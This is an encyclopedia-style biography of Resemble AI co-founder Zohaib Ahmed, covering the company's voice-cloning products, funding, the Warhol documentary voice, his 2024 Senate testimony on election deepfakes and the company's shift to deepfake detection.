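# Zohaib Ahmed, co-founder and CEO of Resemble AI

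## Education, engineering jobs and the founding of Resemble AI

Zohaib Ahmed is a software engineer and the chief executive of Resemble AI, which he and Saqib Muhammad founded in 2019 to sell synthetic voices. He became known outside the industry for the synthetic version of Andy Warhol's voice that Resemble AI made for a Netflix series, and for his testimony on election deepfakes to a United States Senate subcommittee in April 2024. In August 2026 the company announced that it would stop accepting new voice-generation customers, and it now sells deepfake detection. Ahmed was still chief executive in late November 2026, when a security trade site published his article *The growing problem of knowing what's real* under the byline "Co-Founder and CEO".

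### Text-to-speech, voice cloning and deepfakes

Text-to-speech software turns written text into spoken audio. In the post *Advancing research on fake audio detection*, Google engineer Stanton (2019) gave the driving directions in Google Maps and the spoken output of Google Translate as examples, and noted that people who cannot read or who have visual impairments use the technology. Resemble AI began that same year, amid what Stanton described as an "explosion" of recent research on imitating human voices with neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples.

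Voice cloning software learns a person's voice from recordings and then turns typed text into speech in that voice, including sentences the person never spoke. To do this, it has to capture what distinguishes one speaker from another. A common method converts each recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that recordings of the same person give similar lists. Resemblyzer, a free tool that Resemble AI released in 2019, does this with 256 numbers per recording, according to VentureBeat's *Resemble AI launches voice synthesis platform and deepfake detection tool*. Comparing two lists can help judge whether the same person is speaking in both recordings (speaker verification), and giving a list to a speech generator can set whose voice it produces.

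Cloning a voice already required little recorded audio in 2019. VentureBeat reported that a service from the Chinese company Baidu could do it with 3.7 seconds of audio and that another recent system needed about five seconds, while Resemble AI asked for three minutes to make high-quality samples. By November 2026, Ahmed was warning that people with a laptop and a few seconds of sample audio could do what once required a studio.

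A deepfake is audio, video or an image that someone has made or altered with AI so that it passes for a real recording. A cloned voice is a deepfake if someone uses it to impersonate an actor on a call to the actor's bank, but not if the actor agreed to its use in an audiobook and the listener knows the voice is cloned. In 2019 people mostly associated the word with video. VentureBeat used it for media that replaces one person's likeness with another's in an existing recording, and cited a count by the security company Deeptrace of 14,698 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 seven months earlier.

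### From Toronto to Hipmunk

Ahmed has a computer science degree from the University of Toronto. The main evidence for his career between the degree and 2019 is a handful of short biographies on the websites of conferences, a think tank and a podcast. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, and two of these are nearly identical. The biographies list the same main employers but give no dates for the jobs.

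The sources differ somewhat on how senior Ahmed was. A 2020 biography from AWE, an augmented-reality conference, says he led engineering teams at BlackBerry, Hipmunk, Deepen AI and Magic Leap. The podcast page *Zohaib Ahmed on Creating Andy Warhol's Voice Clone* lists him as a lead software engineer at Hipmunk and Magic Leap but only as a developer at BlackBerry, the Canadian phone maker. The more detailed part of the AWE biography also suggests a smaller role at BlackBerry. It credits him with leading work on components of BlackBerry Blend, a program that let people see their phone's messages and files on a computer or tablet. Leading that work is a narrower job than running a team, and is probably the safer description of his role.

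Ahmed was lead engineer of Hello Hipmunk, the travel assistant made by Hipmunk, a San Francisco travel search company that SAP Concur later bought. The biographies call it the first AI assistant for travel, but "first" is best read as Ahmed's own claim. Adam Goldstein, Hipmunk's chief executive, unveiled the assistant at a travel industry conference in Fort Lauderdale, according to PhocusWire's *Hipmunk now helps plan trips using its AI*. Travellers emailed it a question about a trip and got back suggestions for flights, trains, hotels or rentals. The reporters tried "What hotels in Oaxaca in 13 to 20 January", and despite the grammar, the software interpreted the request correctly and returned a few hotels with links to more.

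The first version worked with email and calendars. The following year Hipmunk added Facebook Messenger and Slack, and TravelDailyNews reported that the new version could handle more complex questions in plain English. In VentureBeat's *Hipmunk embraces bots with an A.I. travel assistant for Facebook Messenger*, Goldstein argued that the average traveller runs 20 searches to plan a trip and that the assistant cut this to one conversation.

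### The Hipmunk patents

Ahmed's conference biography mentions a patent on "automatic conversation analysis and participation", but two patents have that title: number 10,007,720, issued in June 2018, and number 10,289,639, issued in May 2019. The inventors on both are Ahmed, Goldstein, Alex Quintana, Eric Palm and Gregory Millam. Patent Leaderboard's *Zohaib Ahmed* includes them in its list of six United States patents from the Hipmunk period. *Zohaib Ahmed* on Trea, another patent index, lists all six under Hipmunk.

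The invention is a program that joins a conversation between people and helps when it can. *Inferring Preferences From Message Metadata And Conversations* (Goldstein, Quintana and colleagues, 2017), a companion application by the same five inventors, describes how it works. Suppose two friends are planning a trip by email and one of them copies in the assistant's address. The program first identifies who wrote each message, because the friends may be flying from different airports or on different days. It checks for spelling mistakes, such as a misspelled city name. It then decides whether to reply and, if so, whether to ask a question or offer options. When it has enough information, it builds a search query, sends it to outside systems such as a hotel's room inventory, and writes back with the results.

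The companion application adds a method for using the data around travellers' messages to guess what they want. A telephone area code suggests a home city, and a country code suggests a language and a currency for prices. An email domain may show that the sender qualifies for a discount. If several people in the conversation share a surname, the program can infer that they are travelling together, and the number of participants helps it guess how many rooms or seats they need. In one claim, the program estimates how engaged a user is from how often messages arrive, and times its replies to suit.

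Hipmunk filed the first, provisional version of that application on 10 November 2015 and the full version a year later, listing Ahmed's address as San Francisco. These are the firmest dates available for Ahmed's time at the company. The patents don't show how the five inventors, one of whom was the chief executive, divided the work. They also have little to do with voices. The assistant handled written messages, and the two patents that Ahmed shares with a different group of colleagues (Goldstein again, with Navin Lal, Zak Lee and Richard Shaffer) concern search queries. Ahmed did bring to Resemble AI experience of turning language software into a product that the public could use.

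### Magic Leap and Deepen AI

Ahmed turned to speech technology during or after his time at Magic Leap, a maker of augmented-reality headsets. AWE describes him as the company's lead engineer for computer vision and deep learning infrastructure and for the data pipeline, the systems that collect data, prepare it and feed it to models in training. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, and speech generators like those Resemble AI later built rely on it. According to his biography on the site of ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, his analysis of user data at Magic Leap led to deep learning models, and from there he began to explore synthetic media and speech synthesis.

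Deepen AI is the least documented of Ahmed's jobs. Biographies from AWE and the AI Accelerator Institute, an events organiser, list the company but don't describe his work there, and the think tank and the podcast don't mention it. It is also unclear when he worked there. Both biographies list his employers as Magic Leap, Deepen AI, Hipmunk and BlackBerry. If that list is in reverse chronological order, as is common, he worked at Deepen AI before Magic Leap.

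### How the company began

Muhammad was Ahmed's former roommate and a fellow gamer, according to the AI Accelerator Institute, and the company now centres its own story on games. Ahmed (2026), in *Why a former voice AI company went all in on deepfake detection*, wrote that the two founders kept finding that voice work in gaming could not keep up with how fast studios shipped, and that "human actors didn't scale". Resemble AI's about page, *Building AI that stops AI misuse*, gives the same account in almost the same words.

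Writers keep changing a game's script during production, and each changed line can mean bringing an actor back to a studio, recording the line and editing it. A large cast multiplies the work. With a cloned voice, a writer can type the new line and hear it within seconds. It is less clear how the founders encountered this problem. None of the employers in Ahmed's biographies was primarily a game studio, so "we kept hitting" may refer to what the two saw as players or heard from potential customers.

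The earliest statements described uses beyond video games. In *Introducing Resemble Clone*, which announced the company's first main product, Ahmed (2019) aimed to help "creatives get over the hurdle of crafting audio content". He offered voices for virtual reality, animated films, audiobooks and Amazon's Alexa, but did not mention video games by name. VentureBeat, covering the same launch, reported that rapid progress in speech research had inspired the founders, who wanted to build a service that could clone voices from fairly small amounts of data. It also reported that Ahmed expected game developers to make voices from actors before full production began, for rough drafts and repeated changes, or to invent new voices to fit a character.

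So the gaming motive was not invented later. Flippin (2023) was already repeating it in *Resemble AI Secures $8M for Voice-Cloning Tech*, a short item on a finance site, three years before the change of business. But in 2019 games were one market among several, and the later account simplifies this. The early press coverage can't settle the matter because it is less independent than it looks. The sentence about creatives and their hurdle appears word for word in Ahmed's announcement, in VentureBeat's report and in a notice from the university incubator that housed the company, which suggests all three drew on one prepared statement.

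In an undated interview with SMPTE, the society of film and television engineers, Ahmed compared the work to visual effects, where an artist can change how smoke appears or how ice breaks and then try again. He wanted directors and producers to have similar control over a voice, including the ability to "direct" a performance after the fact or have the voice speak a language the actor does not know.

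Ahmed also wrote in 2026 that the founders were thinking about detection early on. The record from 2019 partly supports this. Resemblyzer came out some months before the December launch, and the launch announcement presented it as a way to tell real voices from generated ones. In the 2026 post, however, Ahmed described it as a tool for speaker verification, which is a different task. Speaker verification checks whose voice a recording resembles, so a good clone can pass as its target. The founders were plainly thinking about misuse in their first year, but the tool they had released fell short of a general deepfake detector.

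### Founder or co-founder

Sources call Ahmed both "founder" and "co-founder" of Resemble AI, but "co-founder" is correct. Ahmed's own posts name Muhammad as co-founder, and the incubator The Forge lists Muhammad under "Founders" in its profile, *Resemble AI*. The think tank's biography has "Founder and CEO" in its heading and "co-founded" in its text. For the 2024 hearing, Ahmed's testimony was titled *Written Testimony of Zohaib Ahmed, CEO and Founder of Resemble AI*, while the witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) used "co-founder".

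How the two men split the work is less clear. Ahmed has been the public face from the start, and he is the only founder quoted in the 2019 coverage. According to the 2020 conference biography, he oversaw technical development while also serving as chief executive. Muhammad appears in these accounts as a co-founder, former roommate and gamer, with no job title or described role.

### The Forge and the first year

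Ahmed and Muhammad were in The Forge's programme from March to November 2019, according to the incubator's *Resemble AI Raises $2M* (2020). The Forge, which McMaster University funds, offers mentors, seed funding and office space to young technology companies in Hamilton, Ontario, and the Greater Toronto Area. *Resemble AI Raises $2M* gives 2019 as the year Resemble AI was founded, and Ahmed's launch announcement and Senate testimony also give 2019.

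The company went through a second programme in 2019, the investment firm Betaworks' Synthetic Camp, according to Voicebot's 2022 podcast page *Zohaib Ahmed CEO of Resemble AI on Synthetic Voices*. Betaworks then invested in the company's first funding round. Resemble AI had released Resemble Clone quietly earlier in 2019 and launched it publicly that December, a few weeks after the founders left The Forge. The company gave its headquarters as Toronto. By the time of the Senate hearing, the committee's witness list placed Ahmed and Resemble AI in Santa Clara, California.

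## Resemble AI's products, funding and move to deepfake detection

### The first voice products

Ahmed launched Resemble Clone, a voice-cloning service, in December 2019. In a browser-based editor, customers uploaded about three minutes of a person's speech, typed a script and adjusted how the cloned voice delivered each line. Programmers could skip the editor and connect their own software to the service. A few days after the launch, the company announced $2 million in seed funding. Clara Lindh Bergendorff of firstminute Capital, one of the four investors, hoped the product would make audio as easy to edit as animation, The Forge reported.

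Ahmed has said that conversations with film studios convinced him there was a market. In SMPTE's *AI Enables Generative Audio* (2022), he recalled asking someone at Pixar what the studio did when it disliked a voice recording, and being told that it re-recorded the line until it liked the result. According to the same article, though, the technology first proved useful outside the media, in automated telephone systems and virtual assistants.

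The company then added tools for writing and editing. In April 2021 it connected its editor to GPT-3, OpenAI's text-writing model, so that customers could generate advertising copy or a game character's lines and hear them immediately, as The Forge reported. Another tool, Resemble Fill, replaced words in a recording. The company also offered voices in more than 50 languages. According to NVIDIA's *Inception Spotlight*, an undated profile from after July 2020, Resemble AI had more than 150,000 users and 240 paying customers. Some of those customers were banks, telephone companies and call centres, the kinds of business that now buy its detectors.

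### The Warhol voice

The company's "first big use case", according to Ahmed, was *The Andy Warhol Diaries*, a six-part documentary series that Netflix released on 9 March 2022. Warhol had dictated the diaries to a friend, Pat Hackett, mostly by telephone, and the filmmakers wanted viewers to hear the entries in his own voice. Ahmed (2022) wrote in *How Resemble AI Created Andy Warhol Docu-series Narration* that the company found 3 minutes and 12 seconds of usable speech in the archive recordings from the 1970s and 1980s. The cloned voice read about 30 pages of the diaries.

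The company's software cleaned the recordings and used them to make a model of the voice. The creative team then imported the diary lines into the web editor, which produced a first reading of each. They slowed some passages and made the voice rise or fall in others. When a line still sounded wrong, they used a feature called style transfer, in which another person recorded the line with the right emphasis and the software reproduced that delivery in Warhol's voice.

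That person was the actor Bill Irwin. Smithsonian magazine's *Hear an A.I.-Generated Andy Warhol 'Read' His Diary to You*, citing *Entertainment Weekly*, reported that the producers blended Irwin's readings with the cadence of Warhol's Pittsburgh accent, and called the result "slightly stilted". Resemble AI (2022) put the three minutes of audio in the headline of its press release and mentioned Irwin only as "another speaker". The three minutes were therefore how much of Warhol's speech the model needed, not a measure of the acting and editing that went into the narration. None of these accounts gives the share of lines that relied on Irwin. Ahmed told SMPTE that the filmmakers could type a line and "click a few buttons", but that reaching that point had taken about a year and a half. Immerse's *The Rise of Synthetic Audio in Documentary Films* argued that the adjustments and the use of a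 performer made the process, if anything, more mediated than hiring a soundalike.

Resemble AI says it requires consent for every project. Because Warhol died in 1987, the series' director, Andrew Rossi, obtained explicit permission from the Andy Warhol Foundation, which looks after the artist's legacy. Rossi thought the voice clone suited an artist who had spoken of wanting to be a machine. In 1982 Warhol had also started work on a robot double, meant to perform in a stage show based on the diaries, but the project ran out of money.

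According to MovieMaker, the trailer included a statement that the filmmakers had the foundation's permission to recreate the voice with AI. Netflix repeated this in *'The Andy Warhol Diaries’ Trailer Paints a Complex Portrait* on Netflix Tudum. SMPTE reported that the series also tells viewers that the readings are artificial. A year earlier, the makers of *Roadrunner*, a documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain, had drawn criticism for using a synthetic version of his voice to read an email aloud without telling the audience.

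### Safeguards for sale in 2023

Until 2023 the company's main public safeguard was Resemblyzer, the free speaker-verification tool from 2019. Early in 2023 it released PerTh, an audio watermark, for business customers. It had probably used some form of watermarking before then, since Ahmed told SMPTE in May 2022 that the company marked every audio file it generated. On 12 July 2023 it launched Resemble Detect, an audio deepfake detector.

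The same day, Resemble AI announced an $8 million Series A, usually a startup's first large round after its seed money. Reuters' *Voice cloning startup Resemble AI Raises $8 million in Series A* (2023) named Javelin as the lead investor. Voice generation was still the main business. In its press release, Resemble AI called itself "a leader in generative voice artificial intelligence" and announced a tool for converting one voice into another alongside the detector. The safeguards helped attract money. Comcast Ventures, a new investor, was "particularly excited" about safe deployment, and its partners Silberman and Lee gave the consent requirement and Resemble Detect as examples. They also listed co-founder Saqib Muhammad as chief operating officer, the clearest description of his job.

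Ahmed told Reuters reporter Tong that Resemble AI had more than 200 business clients, and the company counted 1 million users. The number of users had grown more than sixfold since NVIDIA's earlier figures, but the number of paying businesses had barely changed. The two sets of figures may use different definitions of a customer, and both presumably come from the company. If they are roughly comparable, Resemble AI was much better at attracting people who wanted to try voice cloning than businesses that would pay for it.

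### Open voice models

In 2025 the company released Chatterbox, a family of three open text-to-speech models, one of which generates speech in 23 languages. Anyone can download them and clone a voice from a short recording. Resemble AI also used the download page, *Chatterbox TTS*, to advertise its "competitively priced" paid service to people who needed higher accuracy or larger volumes.

Resemble AI released DramaBox in the spring of 2026. The user describes a scene and a speaker, and the model generates spoken dialogue with sighs, laughter and pauses. Tedi P, the company's chief technology officer, wrote in *DramaBox by Resemble AI* that it launched in English only, with PerTh switched on by default. Ahmed later said DramaBox had "a novel architecture", but the company's product page, *DramaBox*, describes it as an adapted version of LTX-2.3, an open model from Lightricks.

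Around the launch, the company advertised more than 10 million downloads of its text-to-speech models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. In August 2026 Ahmed gave a figure of more than 17 million for "our open source models", which may be a wider group. He took the total as proof that the company's models hold up under scrutiny. It is better evidence of popularity, though only a rough measure, because one developer or automated system can download the same files many times. The count may also miss some use because Hugging Face did not track downloads on the page for Chatterbox-Turbo, the smallest of the three models.

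### The 2025 round and the $25 million total

Resemble AI began selling to security departments before it stopped selling synthetic voices. In June 2025 it launched a training service that used synthetic voices to stage phishing attacks on a customer's employees (Resemble AI, 2025). On 8 December it launched DETECT-3B Omni, which extended its detection from audio to images and video, and announced a further $13 million in funding.

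| Date | Amount | Investors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2019 | $2 million | Craft Ventures, Betaworks, AET Fund, firstminute Capital | The Forge |
| 12 July 2023 | $8 million | Javelin Venture Partners (lead), Comcast Ventures, Craft Ventures, Ubiquity Ventures, Qasar Younis | Resemble AI |
| 8 December 2025 | $13 million | From earlier rounds: Javelin Venture Partners, Craft Ventures, Ubiquity Ventures, Comcast Ventures. Others: Google's AI Futures Fund, Sony Innovation Fund, Okta Ventures, KDDI Open Innovation Fund, Gentree Fund, Taiwania Capital, Berkeley Frontier Fund, IAG Capital Partners | Resemble AI |

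*Resemble AI Raises $13 Million for AI Threat Detection*, by Arghire, lists a thirteenth investor in the last round, Berkeley CalFund. The company called the round "strategic" and named no lead investor.

These three rounds add up to $23 million, but the company gave its total as $25 million. When the 2023 round closed, Wiggers, in *Voice cloning platform Resemble AI lands $8M*, already reported a total of $12 million, $2 million more than the first two rounds combined. The company described the 2023 money from Ubiquity Ventures and Qasar Younis as follow-on investment, but neither appears among the 2019 investors. They probably invested between those rounds without a public announcement, which could account for the extra $2 million.

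A strategic investor usually wants to use or sell a startup's product as well as own part of it. Okta sells systems that check employees' identities when they log in, and KDDI is a Japanese telephone company. In *Resemble AI Secures $13M to Combat Rising AI Generated Threats*, Ahmed (2025) wrote that investors were "actively integrating" the technology into their own platforms, which he expected to open "immediate paths to market distribution". Google had the closest ties to the company. Google Cloud's *Resemble AI unlocks 2x faster model cycles using AI Hypercomputer* dates the company's use of Google's machine-learning services to 2020. By the end of 2025 Google was an investor, a supplier of computing power and the maker of Gemini 3, the model that Resemble Intelligence uses to explain the detector's results in plain language.

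SiliconANGLE's *Resemble AI hauls in $13M for its different approach to deepfake detection* (2025) described a "pivot from media generation". This was a fair description of where the company was putting its effort, but the products it sold did not reflect the pivot until eight months later.

### The end of voice sales to new customers

On 12 August 2026 the company announced DETECT-World, which *Introducing DETECT-World* (TB, Meade and colleagues, 2026) describes as its third generation of detector. The next day Ahmed announced that Resemble AI would keep serving its existing voice-generation customers but take no new ones. Chatterbox, DramaBox and the other open voice models would stay free to download, and the company would continue its voice research but make no new voice models for commercial sale. It now offers new customers five services: deepfake detection, watermarking, matching a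 voice or face to a known person, spotting familiar fraud patterns, and explaining the results. It also took down more than 300 old posts about voice cloning, text-to-speech and audio editing, which removed much of its own account of the earlier business.

Ahmed gave two main reasons for the move to deepfake detection. First, the company had learned how voice generators work by building them, which gave it "a major advantage" in recognising their output. Second, the number of deepfake attacks it counted was rising, and most of the files involved were images and video, which its voice business did not cover. Ahmed wrote that detection had started "as a companion to voice" and had become what the world most needed from the company.

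The technical reason explains why Resemble AI might be good at detection, but not why it should stop selling voices. If anything, it is a reason to continue, since a company that keeps building generators keeps learning how they work. Ahmed's partial answer was that the research would continue. He also wrote that Resemble AI is "the same company it was in 2019", which is hard to reconcile with that year's funding announcement, where he described its "unique focus" as empowering creatives.

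The product updates also make the change look more sudden than the funding announcements do. In March 2026 the head of product, Obaid Ahmed (not the chief executive), reported new detection features in *The Deepfake Threat Moved Faster. So Did We* (2026), along with a voice feature that let customers correct the pronunciation of specialist words by supplying a short audio sample. Obaid Ahmed had been "pushing for this one for a while" and had healthcare, pharmaceutical and legal customers in mind. In June the company moved its tool for designing new voices to the DramaBox model (Resemble AI, *Voice Design moved to Dramabox model*, 2026). In July it still listed prices for voice products, although by then it introduced itself as a security platform. Management may have made the final decision only that summer, or it may have decided earlier and kept improving the voice tools for existing customers.

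### Competition and investors

Zohaib Ahmed did not discuss the voice business's revenue or competitors in the August post, so any commercial explanation is an inference, and the most obvious one is competition. ElevenLabs, a rival voice company, released its voice-cloning product in January 2023 and passed 1 million registered users within months, according to its investor a16z. It raised $19 million on 20 June, according to Latham & Watkins (2023), a law firm that advised on the deal. Three weeks later, Resemble AI reported 1 million users after three and a half years of selling, and raised less than half as much as ElevenLabs.

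Resemble AI was not obviously behind ElevenLabs in other ways. Its customers had generated 35 years' worth of audio in twelve months, while ElevenLabs' users had made a little over 10 years' worth since January. Resemble AI also advertised a blind test in which nearly 64% of listeners preferred Chatterbox to ElevenLabs. But customers who could run Chatterbox themselves for free had less reason to buy speech from Resemble AI. Watermarking was also becoming less distinctive. In June 2026, ElevenLabs began embedding Google's SynthID watermark in its audio (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*).

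Detection gave Resemble AI access to investors that could also be customers or distributors, in a market that was attracting investment. *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B* (Singal, 2026) reports that Modulate, another company in voice-deepfake defence, raised $25 million in a single round. Resemble AI says it has raised the same amount in its whole history. The December 2025 investors probably made the move to detection easier and may have encouraged it, but neither the funding announcement nor Ahmed's August post links their money to the end of voice sales.

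The first large products after the change were for Microsoft's office software. On 3 November 2026, Resemble AI launched a version of its detector for Microsoft Teams that checks voices and faces during live meetings. On 24 November, it added a plugin for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, so employees can upload a voice note or invoice and ask whether it is real. Releasebot's *Resemble Release Notes* (2026), which reposts Resemble AI's notices, also records that Microsoft named the company a certified deepfake-detection partner for Teams on 19 November. Microsoft lets each organisation choose among certified providers, so Resemble AI competes with other detection companies for Teams customers.

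## What Ahmed has argued about deepfakes and elections

Ahmed began speaking publicly about deepfakes while Resemble AI was still mainly a voice-cloning company. According to his written testimony to the Senate in April 2024, the company started publishing weekly reports on deepfake incidents in the autumn of 2023 and offering them to journalists. It also signed Canada's voluntary code of conduct on AI and joined the Voice Cloning Challenge, a contest in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sought ways to protect people from the misuse of cloned voices. The FTC announced the winners eight days before the Senate hearing, and Resemble AI was not among them. In May 2024, Ahmed spoke on a panel at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank.

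By then the company had given its view of regulation to NIST, the US standards institute, which in December 2023 had asked the public for information to help it carry out a presidential order on AI (NIST, 2023). Resemble AI's response, *RFI Related to NIST AI Executive order*, has no date or signature, so the wording may not be Ahmed's. In it the company called "proactive self-governance" the most promising way to prevent misuse, and proposed a framework made up of its own watermark, detector and detector dashboard. It conceded that current laws fail to fully address synthetic media and that regulation "may help overcome resistance" among voice-cloning providers, but within months Ahmed was asking Congress for much more than that.

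### The Senate hearing of April 2024

The hearing followed a robocall that reached New Hampshire voters just before the state's presidential primary on 23 January 2024. An imitation of President Biden's voice told Democrats to save their vote for November. David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, estimated that there were 5,000 to 25,000 calls, according to Iyer's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing. The caller disguised the number so that the call seemed to come from a prominent local Democrat, who reported it after acquaintances began phoning her. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, said that a street magician had made the recording, apparently with software from ElevenLabs.

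Ahmed opened by playing the senators four short clips of a colleague's voice. He told them that one was real, then revealed that it was the second. He made his recommendations in his written testimony, and several matched something Resemble AI already sold or gave away.

| Proposal | What Ahmed asked for | Related Resemble AI product in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A clear label on AI-generated election content, like the disclaimer at the end of a political advertisement | None |
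| Public register | A database of all AI-generated election content and its origin, plus one for watermarked election audio | PerTh, for the second database |
| Watermarks | A watermark in all election audio, including advertisements, campaign messages and candidates' public statements | PerTh |
| Certification | Standards for watermarks, so that elections use only vetted ones | PerTh |
| Independent audits | Regular security audits and stress tests of watermarks by outside experts | PerTh, as one of the products under test |
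| Detection on platforms | Detectors built into popular services, as phone companies build in spam filters | Resemble Detect |
| Checking tools | An app or website where voters upload suspicious audio | Free online detector |
| Practice attacks | One team in an organisation circulates a deepfake and another tries to catch it | Voice cloning |
| National task force | Companies, agencies, academics and civil society groups agree standards and coordinate the response to AI misinformation | None |
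| Voter education | Public campaigns with good and bad examples of AI in elections | Incident reports |
| Penalties | Fines and legal action for malicious use, and loss of broadcasting licences for outlets that knowingly spread AI-generated misinformation | None |

The proposals work best together. A forger has no reason to label or watermark a fake, so a rule that covered only AI content would mostly affect honest campaigns. Ahmed wanted to watermark genuine audio too. If every speech and advertisement a campaign released had a certified watermark, anyone could check a suspicious clip for one, and its absence would be a warning. Reporters could have run that check on the Biden robocall the same day, whatever software its maker had used. Detectors would help with recordings outside the scheme, and the audits would show whether anyone could forge or remove the watermarks.

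Ahmed did not address recordings that campaigns don't release. Some of the most important come from journalists, opponents or bystanders, and a genuine leaked recording would fail the check just as a fake would. His description of the watermark is also muddled. He called it a "tamper-evident seal" but praised PerTh for surviving compression and changes of speed. A seal that reveals tampering has to break when someone alters the file, while a watermark for tracing the file has to survive. An election scheme would probably need both.

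### Questions and the written reply

When senators asked about gaps in the criminal law, Ahmed pointed to online piracy. Someone who tries to put an NFL video on YouTube won't get past the upload screen, he said, because the broadcast has a watermark and the law punishes piracy strictly. The comparison suits his plan for campaigns to mark their genuine speeches as broadcasters mark games. It works less well for invented speeches, because the filter recognises a game by matching it to something, and there is no original to match when the candidate never made the statement.

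Blumenthal later observed that most voice-cloning tools do not require the consent of the person they imitate, and asked how technology might help trace offenders. Ahmed answered that "we need to hold a lot of generative companies accountable". He said the attackers were using websites and apps from Apple's store, without even writing code. Courthouse News described his position as a call for Congress to crack down on companies that offer voice spoofing to the public. That would have hurt some rivals more than Resemble AI, which said it blocked users who could not supply a consent recording in the voice they wanted to clone. A year later, though, the company released its open Chatterbox models, which people can run without that check.

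Ahmed had proposed in writing a public register of all AI-generated election content, but in that answer he described a neatly categorised database of incidents from which people could learn how attacks work. Such a database is much easier to build, since nobody has to register anything, and it is close to what Resemble AI later published.

Ahmed's view of regulation is less clear. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had proposed an independent oversight body, licences for some AI models and testing before release. In his written testimony, Ahmed called their framework a "positive step", but he did not say at the hearing whether he supported licences. Senator Amy Klobuchar later asked him in writing whether he agreed that the country could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments or a patchwork of state laws. In *Questions for the Record*, Ahmed (2024) backed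 a law requiring clear labels and repeated his calls for a register and voter education, largely in the words of his testimony. He did not say whether voluntary commitments would be enough.

Backing a labelling law implies that they would not, at least for labels. The reply is firmer than the company's comment to NIST, but the two conflict less than they seem to, because the comment was mostly about how voice companies should police their own products and the reply was about what voters should be told.

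### The other witnesses

The two other company founders on the panel were more sceptical of watermarks. Ben Colman, who runs the detection company Reality Defender, objected that watermarks assume everyone will follow the same rules, and that a fake watermark gives "a false sense of security". His company instead estimates the probability that a file is fake, which doesn't require a watermark. In his written testimony, Colman (2024) urged Congress to mandate the removal of dangerous deepfakes, so that spotting them would not be "yet another chore" for the average American.

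Ahmed also wanted platforms to use detectors. He told the senators that Resemble AI had tried for a while to get its technology to the platforms but, with the election only months away, had "skipped the line" and offered a free detector directly to the public.

Rijul Gupta, of the detection company Deep Media, said that watermarking "really doesn't solve that much of a problem", but then recommended invisible watermarks as one of several defences. He was probably objecting to simple or visible marks, which would put him closer to Ahmed than the remark suggests. In *Written Testimony of Rijul Gupta*, Gupta (2024) worried most that deepfakes let politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fake. He called deepfakes a market failure, meaning that the damage to public trust does not fall on the people who make them.

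Scanlan, who had no product to sell, was the least alarmed about the robocall itself. He reported record turnout in the primary, called the recording "kind of primitive" and noted that a human impressionist could have done the same. He was concerned about how easily an amateur had made it. He wanted the states to lead on law enforcement and voter education, with federal help. In his account, reporters and officials warned the public quickly, and a watermark played no part. But the national press was in town for the presidential primary, and Blumenthal pointed out that a city council race might have no local newspaper left to expose a fake.

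### Commercial interest

In his testimony, Ahmed named PerTh as an example of the watermark that all election audio should have. A certification programme could have shut out competitors without an approved watermark. Colman also supported regulation that could benefit his own company, telling Hawley that it should get the platforms "to use us".

Ahmed answers such doubts by arguing that the makers of a technology understand it best. In KBEW 98 Country's *Deepfakes Were an Enterprise Tech Problem; Now They Are Everyone’s Problem*, a company press release that the radio station reposted, he said that building voice models had taught Resemble AI how they "can be weaponized". This is a good reason to listen to him on what the models can do, but a weaker reason to let him choose the remedy, since a company can understand a problem well and still prefer the solution it sells. The independent audits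 count in his favour because they would have exposed PerTh to outside testing. His support for labels also counts in his favour, because labels require no special product.

### Free speech and the courts

Opponents of election-deepfake laws argue that they restrict political speech, including parody. In May 2024 the Senate Rules Committee considered two bills, one against deceptive AI content about federal candidates and one requiring disclaimers on AI-generated political advertisements. Senator Deb Fischer, a Republican, argued that the bills would "increase burdens on speech" and defined AI so vaguely that speakers could not be sure whether they risked a penalty. She also thought the bills intruded on the states' control of elections, according to Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections*. The committee approved both bills 9 to 2, without Republican support. Klobuchar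 had told the April hearing that lawyers from both parties had worked on the deepfake bill so that it would allow satire and survive a constitutional challenge.

Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued California over a similar law, which banned deceptive election content. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 but left its disclosure rule for audio-only recordings in force. In August 2025 he held that the law violated the First Amendment. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

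By this reasoning, a narrow duty to disclose a synthetic voice is probably the easiest of Ahmed's proposals to defend. Compulsory registration and watermarking would burden every campaign, including those that deceived nobody. The threat to broadcasting licences also has practical problems, because federal law forbids stations to censor candidates' own advertisements and social networks do not need a licence to broadcast.

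### What became of the proposals

Neither election bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee returned to deepfakes in May 2025, but Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) shows that the session was largely about the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a property right over AI replicas of themselves. The same month, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. The Act follows Colman's approach of putting the duty on platforms, but it does not cover election deepfakes.

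Labelling made more progress in the states. In April 2024, Klobuchar counted 11 states with laws on election deepfakes. Resemble AI counted 25 that required disclaimers on altered political content in its *Q3 2025 Deepfake Report* (2025). Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, says half the states have passed laws against election deepfakes.

### From elections to workplace fraud

Three weeks after the 2026 midterm elections, Ahmed published *The growing problem of knowing what's real*, which does not mention elections. His examples were a voice note in which a finance chief seems to approve a payment, a job candidate's video and a photograph supporting a claim. He wanted employers to give staff an easy way to check suspicious files, such as the Copilot plugin Resemble AI had launched that week, and did not ask for new laws.

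Ahmed's central argument was that nobody should expect employees to spot fakes. He cited a University of Florida study in which more than 2,200 people judged 200 images of faces and did no better than chance. He also cited a Gartner survey of 297 senior cybersecurity leaders, 41% of whom had dealt with a deepfake attack on an employee's audio call in the previous year. The Florida study tested still images, so it is only indirect evidence about detecting fake voices.

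The harder problem is that the remedy relies on an employee becoming suspicious before asking Copilot about a voice note, but Ahmed himself wrote that fraudulent requests "can sound entirely routine". The company's Teams product depends less on suspicion because it runs during the meeting.

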